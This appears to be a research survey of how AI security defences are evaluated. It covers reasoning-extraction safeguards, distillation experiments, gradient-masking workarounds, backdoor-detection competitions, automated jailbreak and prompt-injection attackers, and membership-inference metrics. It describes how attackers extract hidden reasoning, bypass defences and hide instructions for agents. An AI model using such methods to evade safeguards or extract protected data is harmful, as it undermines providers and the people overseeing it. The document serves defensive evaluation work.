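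OpenAI calls the evaluation adaptive, and the attackers did learn from the replies they received. But they could observe the safeguards only from outside, whereas Kerckhoffs' principle assumes that attackers know how a defence works. A person who has studied the safeguards for weeks may find an approach that an automated attacker wouldn't try.

OpenAI used attacks that had succeeded to train the new model to recognise and refuse requests for its reasoning. If the six attackers tended to rediscover these attacks, the new model would do better on this test than against an unfamiliar attack. The attackers could adapt, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

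The two columns also differ in both the model and the safeguards, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. Besides the new training, OpenAI added classifiers that check inputs and outputs, including data the model sends to outside tools. It also tied each piece of hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that came after it. OpenAI has started to apply some of these improvements to GPT-6 Astra. Running the same attacks on that model before and after those changes would give a better estimate of their effect.

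日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI's document gives no rate for honest requests blocked by mistake. Some honest developers will notice the change, because many programs shorten long conversations by replacing old messages with a summary or cutting tool output. With the new models, this can cause the system to discard later reasoning, so the model has to redo it. The developer then pays more, waits longer and may get a worse answer. OpenAI offers its own tool for shortening conversations without this loss.

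OpenAI also looks for campaigns spread over many accounts. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the company acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the pace rose sharply in the summer. The rise could come from more attacks, better detection or both. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of progress because a proxy network that loses one account can open another.

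### What exact reasoning adds to a student

Hiding reasoning protects a model's abilities only if student models learn more from the exact reasoning than from what customers can already see. OpenAI tested this with a teacher model of roughly GPT-6 Astra's ability that worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. It trained one copy of a student model on the final answers, tool use and reasoning summaries that a normal user would see, and gave another copy access to the exact reasoning.

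OpenAI trained both students with supervised fine-tuning, then a small amount of reinforcement learning. It tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers, and on SEC-bench Pro, another cybersecurity test. The scores below, from 日本時事新聞, are for the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 weighted tokens.

| Test | Stage of training | Student given summaries | Student given exact reasoning |
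|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | After fine-tuning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After fine-tuning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student with the exact reasoning did better in every row. OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber abilities, even when the teacher has only done permitted, defensive work.

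The result changed when the students had a smaller reasoning budget. At about 16,000 tokens, after reinforcement learning, the student given summaries scored 18.0 per cent on ExploitBench and the student given exact reasoning scored 13.6. Accounts of the study differ on when exact reasoning kept its advantage. Asianet Newsable says the advantage lasted at higher budgets, while OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that it lasted only at the highest budget tested. Exact reasoning may have done worse at the small budget because a student trained on long reasoning learns to reason at length and runs out of tokens.

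The table also shows how much a thief could do without the hidden reasoning. On both tests, the student trained on summaries and then with reinforcement learning beat the student that was only fine-tuned on exact reasoning. On SEC-bench Pro, its score rose from 1.5 to 30.6 per cent. Javaheri and colleagues saw a similar recovery in students trained on defended answers. The protection would have looked much stronger on SEC-bench Pro if students had been measured right after fine-tuning, when exact reasoning added 11.8 points, rather than after reinforcement learning, when it added 7.8.

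The experiment used one student model and one training procedure, and OpenAI plans to try others. It compared two versions of that student, both of which learned from the teacher, so it measured the additional value of exact reasoning, not the total value of distillation. If the result holds more widely, perfectly protecting hidden reasoning would make distillation less effective at high reasoning budgets, but an attacker would still have useful training data.

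Attackers can also ask a model to write new reasoning instead of trying to recover its hidden reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum describes attackers who ask a model to grade answers and explain its grading in detail. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader and had asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. A test of whether attackers can recover the original hidden reasoning may not cover these requests.

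### Secrecy and outside checks

Providers have good reasons to keep parts of their defences secret. An attacker who knows which combinations of payment details, timing and wording lead to a ban can avoid them. Account records also contain personal data about customers, including innocent ones.

Secrecy can also let a developer release a product sooner. In June, Anthropic apologised for putting a hidden safeguard in its Claude Fable 5 model. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, Anthropic explains that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. It had expected a hidden safeguard to be quicker to release and to cause very few false positives. Anthropic now says that hiding the safeguard was the wrong trade-off.

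That safeguard limited help with developing advanced language models. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, Anthropic handled some other areas openly, including distillation, by passing requests to another model and telling the user. Still, the episode shows why false-positive rates are hard to check when a safeguard is secret. A customer can complain about a mistaken refusal, but may take a quietly weakened answer as a sign that the model is bad at the task.

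Kerckhoffs' principle allows providers to keep secret the exact threshold at which a classifier blocks a request. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published the general design of their defences, which is in the spirit of the principle. But outsiders can't reproduce the published results from that alone. They would also need Anthropic's rule for deciding who counts as a distiller, and the attackers and test requests OpenAI used.

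Both companies also have an interest in how people read these numbers, because they sell the models they are defending and use the campaigns to argue for stricter export controls on chips. This interest makes outside checks more valuable, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. KultureGeek describes Anthropic's results as the company's own measurements and not yet an independent audit. Anthropic, however, says external teams helped test its classifiers and that it fixed the weaknesses they found.

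An outside evaluator could repeat OpenAI's test under a confidentiality agreement and publish the success rates without revealing the attacks. To check Anthropic's estimate, the evaluator would need to inspect samples of traffic, including traffic that the detectors had classified as normal, which would contain any missed campaigns.

The August researchers found the weaknesses without such an agreement, but repeating their work on OpenAI's models may now be harder. On the day it published its results, OpenAI introduced usage rules that explicitly forbid attempts to extract hidden reasoning. An independent researcher who wants to check the 0.2 per cent figure would therefore probably need OpenAI's permission.

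## How evaluation protocols try to make a failed attack count

An attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak, and the success rate alone doesn't show which. Researchers on adversarial examples have worked on this problem the longest, mainly because so many of their defences were broken after publication. Many of the current rules for evaluating extraction and backdoor defences come from that experience.

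### Lessons from adversarial examples

To make an adversarial example, an attacker usually starts with an ordinary image and changes it in many small steps. At each step the attacker computes a gradient, which gives the direction g in which the classifier's loss rises fastest, and moves the image a little way in that direction:

**next image = Proj(x + αg)**

Here x is the current image, α is the step size, and Proj moves the image back within the permitted amount of change if a step exceeds it. If the gradient is missing or misleading, the attack fails, and the classifier looks robust even when nearby images would fool it.

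*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference. All were said to withstand an attacker who can see the whole model, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on giving the attacker bad gradients. Some of these processed the image with an operation that has no useful gradient, and others changed the image or the network at random.

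Small changes to the attack got round this. Suppose the defence cleans the image x with a function c before classifying it, and c(x) is close to x. The attacker can run c as normal but compute the gradient as if c had left the image unchanged. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. With such methods, Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy of six defences to between 0 and 9 per cent and that of a seventh to 55 per cent. The remaining two, both forms of adversarial training (training the classifier on adversarial examples), kept 47 and 15 per cent.

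They also listed signs that an attack is malfunctioning: random changes find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses, or an attacker who sees the parameters does worse than one who doesn't. Another sign is that an attacker who may change the image without limit sometimes fails, since that attacker could always replace it with a picture of something else.

In their 2019 guidance, Carlini and colleagues turned these signs into a checklist and made adaptive attacks the core of any evaluation. They see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They warn against following the list mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences don't satisfy them all.

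Designers quickly adopted the advice on adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no designers tried such attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked 13 recent defences, almost all of which had withstood adaptive tests, and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed.

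Breaking these defences required no new techniques. Some designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out what to change for their own. Others had set the attack to maximise a quantity that didn't correspond to success, so even a perfect search could have failed. A designer can therefore truthfully report running an adaptive attack that had little chance of working.

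Another response was to standardise the attack. Croce and Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of different attacks that need no manual tuning. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues ran two of AutoAttack's attacks on defences whose original evaluations had known flaws. The table gives each defence's accuracy under attack on 100 images, so a lower number means a better attack.

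| Defence | Original attack | AutoAttack, first attack | AutoAttack, second attack | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of networks | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random changes to the image | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Only the largest activations kept | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Detector for adversarial examples | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |

The ensemble's designers had stopped their attack after ten steps, and AutoAttack is good at correcting that kind of carelessness. It did less well on the defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, where a tiny change to the image can change which ones are kept and make the gradient jump. The adapted attack smoothed out these jumps by averaging over 2,000 slightly altered copies of the image. The last row shows why it helps to run several attacks, since anyone who ran only the second would have thought the detector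 fairly strong.

Few defences have withstood this kind of testing. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists adversarial training as one that still works, but says that it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and doesn't generalise to other threat models. Language-model defences have fared much like those for images. Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that most of the 12 they tested were far weaker than their designers had reported.

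### A protocol, step by step

The advice in these papers adds up to a seven-step procedure, and each step guards against a mistake that researchers have made.

The evaluator first fixes the threat model, which for extraction includes the query budget, the data budget and the interface. Otherwise, the defence's designers can answer any successful attack by saying they never meant to stop it. The threat model should limit what the attacker can do to the system, but not how much thought or computation the attacker uses. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

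Next the designers publish the defence, including the code and the exact trained model they tested. Outsiders can then find errors that a paper doesn't reveal, and attackers don't have to rebuild the defence themselves. For the 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as evaluating them. If the designers keep a key secret, attackers must not be able to work it out by querying the system.

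The evaluator then writes down why the defence is supposed to work. Tramèr and colleagues did this by reading each paper and its code and listing possible weaknesses before they ran anything. A complicated defence often turned out to depend on one or two components. For Neural Cleanse, the list would start with its assumption that the trigger is small. An evaluator who skips this step has little basis for choosing anything but the standard attacks.

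After identifying the assumption, the evaluator designs an attack that violates it and keeps the attack simple enough to debug. This avoids relying on borrowed attacks like those that Tramèr and colleagues found. The evaluator can then check whether the new attack does better than the standard ones. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) proposes a defence for AI agents that read malicious tool descriptions, and tests it with descriptions reworded to look innocent. None succeeded against the defence, but the rewording also lowered the success rate against the baseline. These attacks may therefore have been weaker in general, so their failure is poor evidence of robustness. A more informative result is that two automated methods, which refine an attack over many tries, raised the success rate against the defence, though it stayed very low.

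The evaluator now increases the attacker's effort until success levels off. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the result stays the same. The ensemble in the table would have failed this check. For extraction, the evaluator can raise the query budget until the student stops improving. For backdoors, the evaluator can raise the poisoning rate, but Wu and colleagues found that some defences worked better at 10 per cent than at 5. An attacker who may poison 10 per cent of the data can choose to poison less, so the evaluator should report the attacker's best result at or below each rate.

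After that, the evaluator reports every attack tried, including failed ones, with its settings. A reader can then see what is left to try, and the evaluator can't leave out an inconvenient result. Carlini and colleagues also want results combined input by input. Suppose attack A works on images 1 to 30 out of 100 and attack B on images 31 to 50. Their separate success rates are 30 and 20 per cent, but an attacker who can try both on every image succeeds on 50 per cent. This doesn't apply to backdoor attacks where the attacker has to choose a trigger before the model is trained and can't switch triggers for each image.

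Finally, the designers invite outsiders to attack the defence, because people who have spent months making something work struggle to imagine how it fails. Carlini and colleagues also tell designers to try to prove themselves wrong. But outside attacks are scarce. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed a new one.

### Planting a weakness to test the attack

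An attack may have a bug even if the evaluator follows all seven steps. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes testing for bugs by modifying the defended classifier so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then checking whether the attack can find it.

The test starts with a clean image x and a threat model that allows changes up to a size ε. Zimmermann and colleagues make many copies of x with changes well below ε, and one or more with changes of exactly ε. They replace only the network's last layer, training a new one that puts x and the slightly changed copies in class 0 and the copies at the limit in class 1. Each copy at the limit is then an adversarial example for x, because it is within the permitted distance and the network puts it in a different class.

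The test runs the original attack on this modified classifier and repeats the procedure for many images. The score is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example, and an attack needs at least 0.95 to pass. The test also tries about as many random changes as the attack makes queries. If random changes work nearly as well as the attack, the test was too easy to be very informative.

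Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken the defences in nine of those 11. In one of the other two failed evaluations, the attack found the planted examples only 4 per cent of the time because a bug let part of the network keep changing while the attack ran. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the bug and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example. It also cut the accuracy of the real defence from about 60 per cent to at most 1 per cent.

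The other defence used a detector to reject adversarial examples, but its designers had tested it with an attack that ignored the detector. For such defences, Zimmermann and colleagues run the test twice. The planted example must evade the detector in the first version and trigger it in the second. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck, but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99, and the defence's accuracy fell from a claimed 99 per cent to below 12 per cent.

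Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack moved each image away from the classifier's own answer instead of the correct answer, so it sometimes corrected a classifier that was initially wrong. The test couldn't reveal this mistake because the modified classifier always starts with the right answer. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time.

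Four improved attacks failed the test even though they had broken the real defences. An attack that breaks a defence disproves the robustness claim, so it doesn't need to pass the test. The test matters when an attack fails to break a defence and the evaluator wants to treat that failure as evidence of robustness.

The same idea would work for extraction. An evaluator could deliberately weaken a defence so that it spoils only half of the answers. A competent adaptive attacker should then be able to train a student model about as good as one trained on the unspoiled half alone. If the attacker can't, its failure against the full defence is weak evidence that the defence works.

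Pintor and colleagues take a different approach and monitor the attack while it runs. They define six warning signals:

- The gradient is zero or can't be computed.
- The loss changes sharply when the image barely changes.
- The attack found an adversarial example along the way but returned a later image that doesn't work.
- The loss was still falling when the attack stopped.
- The result fools a stand-in model but not the defended one.
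- The attack fails even when it may change the image without limit.

The fourth signal, for example, uses the lowest loss found so far (in their version the attacker minimises the loss). Let B be this value at the end and A its value ten steps earlier. The evaluator computes

**(A − B) / (highest value − lowest value)**

over the whole run, and stops trusting the result if the ratio is 1 per cent or more.

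The third signal exposed an error in the four most widely used attack libraries, all of which returned the last image instead of the best one. Anyone who used them could have overestimated robustness without making a mistake of their own.

Pintor and colleagues also checked six recent defences from leading conferences, found the sixth signal for all of them, and called all six evaluations unreliable. That is a fair criticism of the attacks, but it doesn't show that the reported accuracies are far off, because an attack can get stuck on a long search and still do well on a short one. Pintor and colleagues also point out that the absence of signals doesn't prove an evaluation is reliable, because the signals cover only known kinds of failure.

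### Hidden triggers

The designer of a backdoor detector usually plants the backdoors used to test it, and can adjust the detector to the known triggers, even unintentionally. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, tried to prevent this in its TrojAI programme, which began work in 2020.

Government staff trained the models and kept the test models secret so that research teams could not inspect each one by hand, because the aim was an automatic detector. The teams received a separate set of training models, built detectors, and submitted them as software packages. The staff ran each package on a machine with no network access and returned the scores.

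Each competition round generally had three sets of models. According to *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), which describes a simple detector entered in several rounds, teams built their detectors on the training set and saw their test-set scores on a public leaderboard. A team can gradually learn about the test set by submitting many times, so the staff also kept a third set, the holdout.

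According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the programme produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. In one image-classification round, several detectors did much better on the training models than on the hidden models in the test and holdout sets. Three consecutive submissions from one team scored very well on the training models and poorly on both hidden sets. The detector would have looked excellent if the team had published only its training results, as researchers without access to hidden models might. Scores on the test and holdout sets were similar, so the teams apparently hadn't tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

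The staff also ran detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. Many that did well in their own round did much worse in the others, although some teams' later detectors transferred better. Later analysis showed that detectors were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the length of training. Providers who buy a detector with a good competition score would therefore need to retest it on their own kind of model.

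The unexpected cause of false alarms was that some clean models had learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that behaved much like planted triggers. Flagging such a model is wrong if the claim is that someone tampered with it, but may be correct if the claim is that an attacker could exploit a hidden pattern.

The results are least informative about the models that now matter most, because only 194 of the 19,264 models were large language models, and the largest had 9 billion parameters. According to the report, traditional detection methods are obsolete for today's large models.

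Hidden triggers stop designers from tailoring a detector to the attack, but they don't ensure that the detector faces an attack designed to evade it. The staff made later rounds harder, but according to the report, many early rounds used simple attacks and the programme explored advanced ones only to a limited extent. An organiser could go further by giving the submitted detectors to a second team and having that team train backdoored models that evade them.

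### What 300 failures in a row establish

Suppose an evaluator has followed the protocol and the attack never succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

If all 300 attempts at an attack fail, the 95 per cent upper bound on its true success rate is 0.99 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, 300 straight failures would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 attempts, all of which must fail.

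Failed attempts have to be independent to count separately towards a bound on an attack's success rate. If an evaluator sends 30 prompts ten times each, and a prompt that fails once always fails, there are only 30 independent attempts. If all of them fail, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the success rate is 9.5 per cent. In extraction, each attempt is a whole training run, so an evaluator may make only three. If all three fail, the bound is 63 per cent.

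Backdoor experiments are easy to misread in the same way. If a trigger fails on 300 images, the bound applies only to that trigger in that trained model, not to another model trained by the same method. Abad and colleagues found that attack success often varied widely between runs. The bound also applies to a detector that misses nothing in a test. One TrojAI round for language models had 12 test models. If six had backdoors and a detector caught all six, it could still miss 39 per cent of such models in the long run.

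A low success rate per attempt may also be enough for a patient attacker. At 1 per cent, someone who can make 200 independent attempts has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound's most important limit is that it covers only the kind of attack the evaluator sampled. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, for example, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had three language models attack three others in 945 contests. The attacker tried to manipulate an AI agent and could revise its approach after each reply. The attacks succeeded 0 to 1 per cent of the time in the first round and 7.9 to 16.8 per cent of the time over 15 rounds.

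If none of the attacks in a third of the contests (315) had succeeded in the first round, the formula would have given an upper bound of just under 1 per cent. That bound would have been right for attackers who try once, but at least about eight times too low for the same attackers with 15 tries. Adding more first-round attempts, however many, would not have corrected it.

### When to stop, and how to count effort

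Researchers have no accepted rule for when an evaluator has tried hard enough. Carlini and colleagues ask designers to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary, which is a good attitude but doesn't provide a stopping point. Stopping when the attack's success rate levels off is more practical, but the rate may level off because the attack is stuck. The attack on the defence that kept only the largest activations could have run for much longer with little progress, because it needed smoother gradients more than extra steps.

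Using several different attacking models may help more than giving one model more attempts. When Jain and colleagues combined the successes of their three attacking models, they found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single model found. The combined attackers also had three times the budget, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. An evaluator could separate the two effects by giving the best model the whole budget and comparing the results.

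A sensible stopping rule would probably require that the attack has passed a planted-weakness test, that doubling the effort no longer improves its results, and that people who didn't design the defence have had a fixed amount of time with the code. The amount of time would be arbitrary, but if the evaluator announced it in advance, readers could at least compare defences given the same amount.

That comparison needs a common unit of effort, which the field lacks. Papers on adversarial examples count gradient steps or queries, Jain and colleagues count rounds, and Libon and colleagues count calls to the teacher but not computation. None of these units measures an expert's time, which often decides the outcome. An expert who notices in an afternoon that a defence assumes a fixed trigger may achieve more than an attacker who makes a million queries. Money could serve as that unit, since queries,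 computers and experts all have a price, but prices change quickly, and a result that cost $10,000 one year might cost a tenth of that the next.

### Can automated attackers replace experts?

Expert time is scarce, so automation would ease most of these problems. Tramèr and colleagues argue firmly against relying on it, concluding from their 13 cases that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because no single strategy would have worked on all 13. They wrote this in 2020, when automation meant a fixed program such as AutoAttack. Language-model agents can now read a paper, write an attack, run it and revise it. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark, measures how well they can break published defences against adversarial examples on their own.

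*Claudini* (2026) makes the best case for using agents to evaluate defences. Its agents repeatedly proposed, programmed and tested new attack algorithms, and the resulting algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods for making language models ignore their safety training or follow planted instructions. The paper argues that such automated research should become the minimum standard for evaluating any defence.

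The agents did significantly worse without access to a library of earlier methods, so they were building on what human experts had already invented. Tramèr and colleagues also used known tools to break the 13 defences they studied, and found that designers had mostly failed to choose and adapt those tools well. An agent that is good at recombining known attacks could still catch many of the usual mistakes. It is less clear that an agent would recognise the hidden assumption behind a new kind of defence, and improving an existing algorithm doesn't test that.

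*AutoDojo* (2026) automates adaptive attacks on defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent will read. A language model rewrites the hidden instructions to get past the defence, using few queries. Some of the ten defences tested still gave protection, especially those that build restrictions into the system around the model instead of relying on prompts or filters.

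A few months later, *APEX* (2026) reported trying AutoDojo on a common set of agent tasks and finding little improvement over the original attacks. It left the result out of its main adaptive tests, on the grounds that AutoDojo put little extra pressure on the defence. The paper deserves credit for mentioning the attempt, but readers would learn more from the numbers. The defence may have been strong, or AutoDojo may have been weak against that model. Running AutoDojo on a version of the defence with a known flaw would help show which.

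For now the evidence supports using automated attackers as a minimum test, not as a substitute for experts. They are cheap enough to run on every defence, and they can repeat the same procedure on 15 defences, which an expert would not want to do. A successful automated attack is as good as an expert's, but if the attack fails, the evaluator still has to show that the attacker was capable of succeeding. OpenAI's test of its updated safeguards, which used six AI models as attackers, has the same limitation.

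In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando and colleagues (2025) doubt that better attackers will be enough. They argue that researchers made slow progress even on small changes to images, and that the problems researchers now study in language models are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate. Extraction fits this description. Anyone can check whether an image has changed by more than ε, but whether a student has acquired a teacher's abilities depends on the tests, the training method and how long the thief continues training afterwards.

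One response is to make narrower claims. Whether an attacker has recovered a particular piece of hidden reasoning is a much clearer question than whether distillation has succeeded. But a narrower claim excludes more attacks, including training on the model's final answers. Backdoor success can be easier to measure, because an evaluator who planted a trigger with a fixed response can count how often it works. This advantage shrinks when the planted behaviour is something like subtly insecure code, where people may disagree about whether the backdoor has fired.

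## Which quantity to report

Two evaluators can agree on an experiment's results and still disagree about the defence because they summarise those results differently. The clearest examples come from privacy research. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a particular record, such as a patient's X-ray, was in a model's training data. The attack works because models tend to be slightly more confident about examples they were trained on.

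### The average record and the most exposed one

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, analysed 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. Their attack, LiRA, compares a model's confidence on an image with the confidence of other models, some trained with the image and some without it. They set the threshold so that the attack wrongly identified 0.1 per cent of the images outside the training data as training images. At that threshold, it correctly identified 4 per cent of the training images over the whole collection. They also used the same models and attack scores to repeat the calculation for each image separately, with the same limit on false positives, and found that the attack correctly identified the most exposed image in 99.9 per cent of the models trained on it.

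To show how an average can hide this, Aerni and colleagues imagine a "defence" that announces whether one particular person is in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. If an evaluator pools the results for D records, then

**true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + 1/D**

where the true-positive rate is the share of training records that the attack recognises. With 50,000 records, this person's complete loss of privacy adds at most 0.002 percentage points. Adding more records makes the defence look even better.

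Aerni and colleagues then retested five real defences, none of which comes with a proof. HAMP scrambles the confidence scores a model returns, and RelaxLoss stops the training loss from falling too low. SELENA trains its final model on predictions from other models, and the predictions for each example come only from models that weren't trained on it. Data-free distillation trains a student model on synthetic images. Self-supervised learning learns mostly from unlabelled images, and they tested two versions of it, SimCLR and MoCo.

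The study trained 64 models for each defence, because training thousands would have taken too much compute. It planted 500 canaries, which are records chosen to be about as exposed as the most exposed real record. Most were mislabelled images. The table gives the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. DP-SGD is a training method based on differential privacy, tuned here to three levels of accuracy.

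| Training method | Test accuracy | Ordinary records | Canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Self-supervised, SimCLR | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised, MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
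| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

Data-free distillation was the best of the five defences on ordinary records but the second worst on canaries. The evaluators attacked data-free distillation and RelaxLoss with plain LiRA in both columns, so the increase in attack success for these two defences comes entirely from which records they counted. Against HAMP and the self-supervised models, they also used a stronger attack, which for the self-supervised models needs access to the network's internals.

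Without a defence, the attack did about as well on mislabelled canaries as on the most exposed real image, and real data sets contain wrong labels too. A designer could still object that such canaries are unusual. That objection is stronger for SELENA, whose canaries were mislabelled copies of other training images. Aerni and colleagues found similar pairs in CIFAR-10, but they show only a handful.

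Averages can mislead in the same way when researchers evaluate backdoors. If an attack on a ten-class model succeeds half the time for one target class and never for the others, its average success rate is 5 per cent, but an attacker would choose that one class.

### Why privacy researchers allow so few false alarms

Early studies of membership inference reported accuracy, the share of correct guesses. In a test on 1,000 training records and 1,000 others, one attack might identify 20 of the training records with certainty and guess at random on the rest, which gives an average accuracy of 50.5 per cent. Another might do very slightly better than chance on every record and reach the same accuracy. Only the first attack provides reliable information about a particular person. Showing this difference requires a measure with a strict limit on false positives.

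*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), which introduced LiRA, made this argument and criticised earlier papers for reporting results at false-positive rates between 3 and 40 per cent. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a popular attack that only checks whether a record's loss is low identified no training records, which is worse than guessing.

The choice of measure can also change how effective a single attack appears. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) tested one attack at two thresholds. At the first threshold, the attack's advantage (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) was 22.4 percentage points, but only 59 per cent of the records it identified as training data were correct. At the second, the advantage fell to 1.2 points, but 93 per cent were correct. Someone who wants to expose a few people with confidence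 would prefer the second threshold, although the attack looks almost useless there when judged by advantage.

Recent papers largely report results at low false-positive rates. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) reports the true-positive rate at a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate in all its tests. *LeakBoost* (2026) also reports an average over the whole low range, because a result at a single point can be unstable. The 2021 paper recommended publishing the full curve of true positives against false positives, and the 0.1 per cent point is only a convenient place to read that curve.

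### Differential privacy as the method to beat

Differential privacy is a guarantee about every record, including the most exposed one. For any attack on any record, it ensures that

**true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ**

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. At ε = 1, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent can recognise a given record at most about 0.27 per cent of the time. At ε = 8, the right-hand side is greater than 1, so the formula sets no limit at that false-positive rate.

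DP-SGD provides this guarantee by limiting how much any one example can influence each training step and by adding random noise. A small ε needs a lot of noise, which lowers accuracy. Designers of other defences could therefore claim that their methods were more useful than DP-SGD, but they had compared them with poor versions of it. None of the original evaluations of the five defences used a DP-SGD model with more than 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

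Aerni and colleagues reduced the noise until DP-SGD was about as accurate as the other defences. This raised ε above 3,000 and made the privacy guarantee worthless. In practice, DP-SGD still protected the canaries far better than the other defences. With model accuracy at 88 per cent, the attack identified 2.7 per cent of the canaries, compared with 28.5 per cent for HAMP, the best of the five other defences.

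The evaluators conclude that none of the five defences can compete with well-tuned DP-SGD. Their results support this up to an accuracy of about 91 per cent, but the comparison is less clear above that. SELENA is more accurate than the last DP-SGD model in the table, and the attack has a lower true-positive rate against it, 52.7 against 63.2 per cent. SELENA exposed a canary mainly when the canary's copy was also in the training data, which was the case only half the time. When the copy was always there, the attack recognised 99.7 per cent of the canaries, so the 52.7 per cent figure depends heavily on how the evaluators placed the copies.

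An extraction defence likewise needs to be compared with the simplest measure that worsens the service for customers by the same amount. Savani and colleagues did this by comparing antidistillation sampling with a teacher that just answers more randomly.

### Later work on exposed records

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, found the same pattern in hospital data. They trained 200 models on each of seven data sets and scored every patient by how well an attack could distinguish models trained on that patient's data from models trained without it, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect. The attack's overall score was close to 0.5, but its score for a few patients was almost 1. In an emergency-department data set, patients with Medicaid, US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared more than twice as often among the most exposed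 records as in the full data set.

Knolle and colleagues also found that protecting each record doesn't give each patient the same protection. At ε = 1, some patients' scores exceeded the limit that differential privacy sets for a single record, because those patients had contributed several records.

Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, warn that the usual experiments can also exaggerate the danger. Evaluators normally draw all their training sets from one fixed collection, so the sets overlap and the models vary less than they would with fresh data. If each set contains N of the N₊ available records, the variance shrinks by a factor of roughly

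**f = 1 − N/N₊**

When each model trains on half of the collection, f is 0.5, and the gap between models trained with and without a record, relative to their spread, appears about 1.4 times its true size. A true score of 0.69 would then be measured as 0.76.

Jälkö and colleagues also found that when results are pooled, using one threshold for all records can give an average false-positive rate of, say, 0.1 per cent while the rate for individual records is much higher or lower. In their experiments, this made the average record look more exposed than it was. They propose rescaling each record's scores before pooling them, which needs no extra training.

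Aerni and colleagues reused one collection and pooled the canaries, and their figures may need some correction for both reasons. But they tested HAMP and DP-SGD in the same way, so these errors are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference between the two.

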